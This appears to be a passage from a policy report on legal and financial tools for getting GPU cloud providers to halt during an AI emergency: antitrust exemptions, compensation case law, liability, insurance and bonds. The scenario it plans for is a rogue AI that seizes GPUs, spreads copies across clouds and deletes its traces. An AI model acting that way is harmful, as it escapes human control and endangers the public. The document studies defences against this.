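Section 708 also provides a defence to breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. This would help a neocloud whose contracts do not let it suspend service for a voluntary halt. The provider must still limit its customers' losses where it can, and the law does not replace the provider's own lost income.

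The procedure is too slow to start on the day of an emergency. During the pandemic, the US emergency-management agency held a public meeting on a medical-supplies agreement on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August, almost three months later. An agreement on AI halts would need to be in place beforehand and be open to small providers. The pandemic agreement was meant to increase supply. The wording of section 708 does not rule out an agreement meant to reduce supply, but nobody has tested whether the section can support one.

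### Exemptions in EU law

Article 101(3) of the EU's main treaty exempts agreements that restrict competition if they meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable, and it must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

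A halt that prevented a disaster would benefit consumers, and its organisers could argue that no milder step would work. The last condition for an exemption is harder to meet because a total halt removes all competition while it lasts. The case weakens as more providers join. A halt on one dangerous model would be easier to defend, since providers would keep competing for other work.

Companies normally judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption from EU competition rules, and a regulator or court may later disagree. In April 2020 the European Commission gave written reassurance to a group of medicine manufacturers that wanted to coordinate supplies for hospitals. The Commission could do the same for a halt, though its reassurance would not bind national courts. The rules also don't apply to conduct required by law if the law leaves companies no choice. A US agreement under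 section 708 would not protect the large cloud providers' European business.

### Proposals for AI companies

In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two U.S. senators and two representatives introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the sponsors and support the bill, explains how it would work. The bill would protect companies that share information about listed AI risks, or that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI because of those risks. These risks include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce such risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

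Whether this would cover a GPU halt depends on the final wording. A June version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers joint limits on the "deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, which is broad enough to include most of what a provider would switch off. It protects the exchange of "information or assistance" for that purpose. It is unclear whether money counts as assistance, so paying rivals to join might remain risky.

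Congress has made narrow exemptions from competition law before. The U.S. Code section *Collaboration and Coordination* exempted some joint work on medical countermeasures from both federal and state law, with a 17-year limit and regular reports to Congress.

An antitrust exemption for AI companies faced political opposition in late 2026. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both exemptions and new regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction to the companies' request for a broad exemption.

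Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Just Security objects that the agencies often take months to review a proposal, and that their guidance can't prevent private lawsuits. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer proposals about pandemic health and safety within seven days.

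### When an order to close requires compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts have often refused to apply this requirement to emergency measures that destroy property or shut businesses.

Miller v. Schoene (1928) arose after Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 for the cost of felling and nothing for the trees. The Supreme Court held that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property may destroy one to save the other. In United States v. Caltex (1952), the Court held that the US Army owed nothing for oil depots it blew up in Manila in 1941 to keep them from advancing Japanese troops, though it had paid for the fuel and equipment it used. If a rogue AI were about to take over a provider's GPUs,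 the government could make a similar argument for shutting them down without compensation.

United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958) is closer to a halt because the property survived. During the Second World War the government closed most gold mines so that miners would move to mines producing more useful metals. The owners lost their income for years but got no compensation, since the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. It did have to pay in United States v. Pewee Coal (1951), where it had seized a coal mine to prevent a strike. By the same reasoning, the government would probably have to pay for GPUs it took over for its own researchers, but not for GPUs it only ordered switched off.

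Owners of businesses closed during the pandemic mostly lost too. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected a claim in Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf (2020), partly because the closures were temporary. In Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against a Mississippi salon that had closed for about seven weeks. Landlords did better in Darby Development v. United States (2024), where another appeals court let them pursue a claim over the national eviction ban. That ban had forced them to let nonpaying tenants stay in their buildings, whereas an order to switch off a GPU doesn't let anyone else use it.

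A GPU owner would have a stronger claim to compensation after a long halt than after a short one. In Tahoe-Sierra (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as automatically requiring compensation, and told courts to weigh the facts of each case. If a GPU lasts five years, a two-month halt would use up about 3% of its life, and a two-year halt would use up 40%.

A provider that accepts a voluntary request has almost no claim to compensation, because the government has taken nothing from it. It might have one if officials used threats. In A & D Auto Sales v. United States (2014), car dealers sued after General Motors and Chrysler ended their franchises as part of a government rescue. The appeals court accepted that coercive government pressure on a third party could amount to a taking, though the dealers still had to show that they had lost something of value.

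### Why a provider might wait for an order

Even without compensation, an order would protect a provider better than a request against claims from customers and under competition law, because obeying the law is not conspiring with competitors. A provider that expects an order soon may therefore keep running until the order arrives.

A provider could fully intend to obey a compulsory order to halt and still have reason to ignore a voluntary request. Suppose the 1,000-GPU provider, with its $1.5 million in cash, expects an order in two weeks. If it stops at once, it will have about $1.0 million left when the order comes, enough for a month of compulsory closure. If it keeps running until then at unchanged rents, it will have nearly $1.7 million, enough for about seven weeks. Waiting for the order leaves it about $0.65 million better off, or $1.4 million if rents double in the meantime.

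A government could reduce the advantage of waiting by promising that any later compensation would count from the day each provider stopped. It could also shorten the gap between the request and the order. If providers expected an order within hours, they would gain little by waiting, but the voluntary stage would then hardly matter.

### Public money and its conditions

US agencies can spend only money that Congress has approved, so an official can't promise payments on the day of an emergency unless a fund already exists. In March 2020, Congress passed its main pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The provider in the example could last two weeks without help, but many others could not.

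EU governments also need the Commission's approval for most aid to companies. EU law allows aid for damage caused by "exceptional occurrences", and in March 2020 the Commission took no more than a day to approve Denmark's compensation for cancelled events. A government would still have to show that the emergency caused the losses, which may be harder if the provider chose to stop.

Under the 2020 US relief law, airlines that took payroll grants had to keep their staff, stop share buybacks and dividends for a time, and limit executives' pay. The larger ones also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Similar terms for GPU providers could prevent owners from withdrawing the money while still letting the companies pay their engineers. The government could also refuse to pay unless lenders postponed repayments. Ramzanali warns that lawmakers in a crisis shelve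 reforms that take time to design, which is a reason to draft such terms in advance.

Small providers could break competition law by negotiating jointly. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) that the boycott was illegal per se. Providers that agreed with each other to keep running until the government raised its offer would face the same objection, so each should bargain separately.

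## Would liability rules keep a nearly insolvent provider offline?

A government could let victims or the state claim money from a provider whose machines cause harm, which would make it more expensive to keep running during a halt. Unlike paying providers to stop, this would need little public money and no fund paid for by competitors. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the providers with the most reason to defy a halt often have very little.

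### When a penalty is large enough

A provider that looks only at its own finances stops if

p × min(L, A) + R ≥ G

- p is the chance that a court or regulator holds it liable.
- L is the amount of the liability.
- A is its reachable assets, meaning whatever claimants can take once lenders with a prior claim have had their share.
- R is the value of the reputation it would lose by running.
- G is what it gains by running instead of stopping.

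The term min(L, A) is the smaller of the liability and the assets. In the 1,000-GPU example, the provider gains $9.1 million by running for three months at doubled rents. Suppose claimants could collect only $2 million because the lender has first claim on the GPUs. The provider could then lose at most $2 million in a lawsuit, however much the court awards. With an 80% chance of liability, its expected loss is $1.6 million, so it would stop only if running would also cost it at least $7.5 million through damage to its reputation. The hoped-for company sale in the earlier example put only $3 million at stake, which is too little to make it stop.

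If rents don't change, the gain from staying online is only $4.3 million. The same provider would then stop, because $1.6 million plus $3 million is $4.6 million, slightly more than the gain. Liability can change the decision when the two totals are this close, but in a severe shortage they are much further apart.

The $2 million is an assumption, and the actual amount could grow during the halt, since running at doubled rents would add about $6 million in cash over three months. If the company kept all of it, the expected penalty would rise to $6.4 million, which is still too low. Owners who expected a lawsuit might also pay the money out to themselves first, although courts can reverse some payments that leave a company unable to pay its creditors.

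Even this calculation is too optimistic for the weakest firms. Without help, the example provider would run out of money about halfway through a three-month halt. Its owners would lose the company if they stopped operating, and a court could do nothing worse to them for staying online unless it could make them pay from their personal wealth.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability and will treat it exactly like a $30,000 one. In Shavell's model, such people take up dangerous activities too readily and spend too little on making them safe.

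How far a nearly insolvent provider underspends on precautions depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose better security would cost a provider $1 million and cut the chance of a rogue AI taking over its machines from 40% to 20%. If a takeover would cause $50 million of harm, the spending is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $10 million.

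Under strict liability, paying for the security saves the provider 20% of its assets on average, so it pays only if it has at least $5 million. Under negligence, reasonable care frees it from liability altogether, so paying saves it 40% of its assets on average and is worthwhile if it has at least $2.5 million. A provider with $2 million would not pay for the security under either rule.

A negligence rule has this advantage in getting providers to run more safely, but not in getting them to stop, because a provider that shuts down causes no harm and owes nothing under either rule. Negligence might even help some providers stay open, since one with excellent security could argue that it had behaved reasonably without halting.

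### Could ignoring a request be negligent?

In the United States, a person suing for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. Many courts also refuse claims for financial losses without injury or property damage, which could exclude many of the people an AI emergency would harm.

A provider's first defence would probably be that hundreds of others also kept running. The classic answer is *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), an appeals-court decision about two tugs that lost coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one towing company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a precaution. Since some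 operators had thought radios necessary, he was willing to say that they were right and the rest too slow.

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had switched off their AI machines, a victim could make the same point about them. The victim would also have an advantage over the barge owners, because the provider had received the warning and ignored it. But Hand relied on the fact that a radio was cheap, whereas a halt costs a small provider nearly all its income. The masters of four other tows had also taken shelter after hearing a milder forecast, which showed that experts at the scene thought the danger was real. In an AI emergency, experts might disagree about the danger.

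Under the rough formula Hand later gave in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Stopping for three months at unchanged rents would cost the example provider $4.3 million. If running could cause $50 million of harm, the provider would be negligent not to stop once the chance of that harm was above about 9%. A court would have to estimate that chance afterwards, and should count only the harm that this provider could have prevented by stopping.

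### Proving that one provider caused the harm

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the judgment-proof problem from the disappearing-defendant problem, in which nobody brings the injurer to court. GPU providers might benefit from both. A rogue AI could spread copies over many clouds, move between them and delete its traces. Neoclouds that rent out bare machines might have no useful records.

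Even with perfect records, a provider could argue that the AI would have rented or seized someone else's GPUs if its own had been off. Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual rules of proof for victims in this position. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired at once and nobody could tell whose shot hit the victim, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the same court allowed claims against drug makers in proportion to their market shares. Courts have rarely extended market-share liability beyond the drug in that case.

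Dividing liability by each provider's share of the GPUs would make proof easier but shrink the claim against each firm. If an AI using a million GPUs caused $1 billion of harm, a provider with 1,000 of them would owe $1 million. The provider in the example could pay that from its assets and still be far better off than if it had gone offline.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rogue AI does harm from the provider's machines, a 25% chance that victims can trace the harm there and a 50% chance that a court finds negligence. Multiplying these chances gives a p of 2.5%, so the expected penalty on $2 million of assets is $50,000. The 80% used above is plausible only for a rule that penalises running the machines at all, which inspectors can check from electricity use.

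### What hosts owe for their customers' conduct

Victims might instead try to hold a provider responsible for helping a customer do wrong. The US Supreme Court made such claims harder in copyright law on 25 March 2026, in Cox v. Sony. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion before the case reached the Supreme Court.

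The award rested on two claims. An appeals court rejected one, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the other, that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Victims can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing nothing is not enough. Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between selling a product and providing a service, since a service provider can end the relationship once it learns what a particular user is doing.

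Cox v. Sony doesn't decide a negligence claim, which would concern the provider's own choice to keep running. GPU providers would probably still cite it, with some reason, because most of what runs on rented GPUs is lawful. The two other justices would have kept liability for aiding and abetting a wrong. They noted that courts can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is practically certain. A general warning about rogue AI would hardly show such knowledge. A notice that identified a rogue AI on a particular provider's machines would be much stronger evidence of it, so authorities that can trace the AI should send specific notices. If the AI had broken in rather than rented, the provider would not have aided a customer, and the claim would depend on the provider's security.

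Current AI laws do little to fill the gap. The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that neither this threshold nor those in a revoked US executive order and voluntary British guidance attach any duty to inference. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also targets developers of the largest models. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content that customers store, unless a host knows of it and fails to act, but it is unclear whether a running AI counts as stored content.

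Two American measures addressed companies that own computing clusters, but neither is in force. The order revoked in January 2025 required some of these companies to report to the government. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the reporting rule began at 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take tens of thousands of H100s. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold and would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's models promptly. A provider with 1,000 GPUs would have been exempt from both.

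*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing providers should have legal duties to keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal focuses on the largest workloads to limit the burden on everyone else. That makes sense for supervising the training of advanced models, but a halt meant to prevent a rogue AI from running anywhere would need similar duties for much smaller firms.

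### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every provider to carry insurance for the harm its machines might cause. Few would buy enough by choice, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's example of a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover, that share is 70%. For a provider with $2 million that might cause $50 million of harm, it is 96%.

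If that harm had a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium would be $500,000 a year, or about $42 per GPU per month, which is a tenth of the example provider's normal profit. The provider could therefore afford insurance if the risk were that low and an insurer were willing to price it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance leads customers to take more care if insurers can observe how careful each one is, and less if they can't. Compliance with a halt would be unusually easy to observe, since an insurer could read the provider's electricity meter. The insurer could cancel the policy the day a provider kept running during a declared emergency. But this would have an effect only if the law barred uninsured providers from operating and someone enforced the ban within hours.

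Insurers might also refuse to sell cover. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen insurers offered American pollution cover in 1983, with more than 40 companies sharing the risk. By the end of 1984, London reinsurers had withdrawn and about eight pollution insurers were left in the world, most of them covering small sites such as petrol stations. A rogue AI could strike many insured providers at once, which is the kind of loss reinsurers most want to avoid.

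### Bonds posted in advance

A bond is money, or a guarantee from an insurer or bank, that a company hands over in advance and loses if it breaks a rule. It solves the problem of reachable assets because the owner no longer holds the money. If the example provider had an 80% chance of forfeiting the bond, deterring it would require a bond of $9.1 million divided by 0.8, or about $11,300 per GPU, ignoring its other assets and reputation.

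That is more than a third of what an H100 cost in mid-2025. If the provider borrowed the money at 14%, the interest would be about $132 per GPU per month, a third of its normal profit. The amount would also need regular updates, since the bond would need to be about $17,300 if rents tripled instead of doubling. A marketplace host with eight gaming cards would need a bond of about $6,900, which the platform could collect by holding back part of the host's earnings.

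The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas. Oil and gas companies there could pump a well until it was nearly dry and then go bankrupt, leaving the state to seal it. From March 2002, every company had to post a bond or similar security when it renewed its yearly licence. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the timing of these renewals to measure the rule's effect. The state assigned each firm its renewal month, so firms could not choose when the rule first applied to them.

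About 10% of firms normally left the industry each year, and Boomhower found that the bond raised this by five to seven percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in 2002, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in both years. Small firms that remained produced about 5% less. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. The rate at which firms broke environmental rules fell by about 23%.

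Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry, while large drillers' violations barely changed. This is strong evidence that small firms had been risking damage they could not pay for.

Texas bonds were still too small, covering only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the bill for abandoned wells at a record $202 million. A GPU bond could become outdated faster, because GPU rents can double in weeks.

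A GPU bond would also cover a less certain event. Every well eventually needs sealing, so drillers expect the expense, but a provider might think a halt too unlikely to plan for and see the bond mainly as a tax. Texas could also refuse to renew a driller's licence. Most GPU providers need no licence to operate, so a government would first have to create one or persuade providers to post bonds by contract.

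### Making parents, lenders and directors liable

Another way to increase reachable assets is to let victims claim from somebody richer. Akey and Appel studied the reverse, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that protected some parent companies from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Before the decision, some federal courts held parents liable if they could have controlled a subsidiary, while others used a narrower test. The Supreme Court imposed a narrow test nationwide. Akey and Appel compared plants in places where this changed the law with plants in places where it did not. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, which had an average of 2.8 plants each.

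They found the 5% to 9% rise in toxic releases described earlier, measured over five years. Plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. The effects were concentrated at plants whose parents already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. Parent liability therefore affects conduct, most of all when money is short. But the change was modest even though pollution controls cost far less than closing, so similar liability would probably not make many GPU providers give up two months' income.

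Under the Supreme Court's test, a parent company pays for a subsidiary's pollution if it ran the polluting operations itself or if a court disregards the separation between the two companies, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*. A similar rule for AI would probably apply to an operating company that runs GPUs held by a separate entity. It would not apply to investors who only own shares. Many small providers have no rich parent company to sue anyway.

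Nearly all indebted providers have a lender, and a lender with a claim on the GPUs is currently paid before most victims in a bankruptcy. If a law reversed that order and the example provider's GPUs were worth $18 million, the owners would risk no more than before, but the lender could lose $18 million. If the chance of liability were 80%, the lender would demand that the provider stop. At 2.5%, the lender's expected loss would be $450,000, less than the $2.1 million in loan payments due over three months, so the lender would probably prefer to keep collecting payments. Lenders would also charge small providers more, or stop lending to them, as soon as the law passed.

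Directors could face personal fines or prison. Shavell points out that people with few assets may still fear imprisonment, though he also notes that criminal penalties are costly for society. The larger difficulty is that refusing to join a voluntary halt is not an offence. Prosecutors would need a separate crime, such as knowingly giving computing power to an AI system that the authorities had identified as dangerous.

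### Moving the risk to companies with nothing to lose

Stricter liability gives large firms a reason to pass dangerous work to small ones. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned by two of its former employees. Production contaminated the workplace and the James River in Virginia. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the authorities fined the small company $3.8 million, which it never paid because it was worth $32 by then.

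Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) examined whether such cases were part of a wider trend in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied occupational hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to separate the dangerous work from its assets. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries. The long delay matters to their argument, but an AI emergency might do its harm within days, so a large neocloud would have to move its GPUs into a separate company before the emergency.

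Evidence from chemical spills is mixed. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared US states from 1987 to 1995 and found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, once they accounted for states with more serious spills being more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, the rule appeared ineffective. They also found signs that firms were passing riskier processes to smaller companies. Another version of the paper more cautiously concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that their number had not necessarily grown.

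More recent research finds a similar movement in oil. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, shows that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be sold to lower-revenue companies, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after a sale. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company with low costs can sometimes keep an old well profitable for longer, so selling a well is not necessarily an attempt to avoid paying to seal it.

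A neocloud worried about liability could likewise sell its old GPUs, such as H100s, to a company with no other assets, which might run them cheaply and honestly until an emergency came. To discourage this, a law could keep the seller liable for a year after the sale unless the buyer had posted a bond.

### Firms that close early or move abroad

A bond requirement would probably drive some weak providers out of business before any emergency, as it did in Texas. That would help a halt, because their GPUs would mostly pass to stronger companies, which have more to lose, and there would be fewer companies to persuade. But the industry would become more concentrated, and customers would lose some of the cheapest suppliers. Shavell adds that rules based on wealth can exclude the wrong firms. For example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage but only $100,000 on average.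 Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out some people who could easily pay for the average harm.

GPU rental can also move abroad more easily than oil drilling, since customers use the machines over the internet. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight by one country could send AI work to places with weaker rules. Existing data centres would take time to move, but a company choosing where to put its next thousand GPUs could avoid a country that requires the bond. That would also put those GPUs beyond the reach of the country's courts in an emergency. A country could require the bond from any provider that sells to its residents, but this would be hard to enforce against a small foreign host.

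A licence might add a stronger penalty than damages, because a provider that lost it would lose future profits as well as assets. Over the 36 months of its loan, the example provider expects normal profits worth about $11.4 million today. An 80% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $9.2 million, barely more than the $9.1 million it gains by running. Selling the GPUs to another licensed company would reduce the loss, and a provider that expects to fail anyway has no future profits to protect. If the licence required its holder to stop on request, the halt would also no longer be voluntary.

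### Combining liability with payment

Payment and liability work better together, because payment reduces what a provider gains by running and keeps it solvent, so it still has something to lose. With the survival payment described earlier, the example provider's gain over three months at doubled rents falls from about $9,100 to $6,000 per GPU. The income payment reduces it to $4,800. The bond can shrink in proportion to the gain.

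| Chance of losing the bond | Bond per GPU, no payment | With survival payment | With income payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $11,300 | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $18,200 | $11,900 | $9,600 |
| 20% | $45,400 | $29,900 | $24,000 |

If the chance of losing the bond is 20%, the bond must be close to the price of the chip, even when combined with the income payment. The terms of forfeiture therefore matter as much as the amount of money. The chance of forfeiture would be very low if the payer had to prove that a provider's machines had harmed someone. A standby contract could instead make the provider forfeit the bond whenever its machines drew power during a declared halt, so the payer would need only a meter reading. The arrangement would still be voluntary because the provider would have agreed to it before any emergency, in return for a fee.

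Such a bond would also make a provider less likely to break a standby contract once rents had doubled. A provider without spare cash would need over 90 years to build up $6,000 from its fees, at slightly more than $5 a month per GPU. The payer would therefore have to put most of the money into an account that the provider could claim only after staying offline. For the weakest providers, the bond would then be a delayed reward for stopping.
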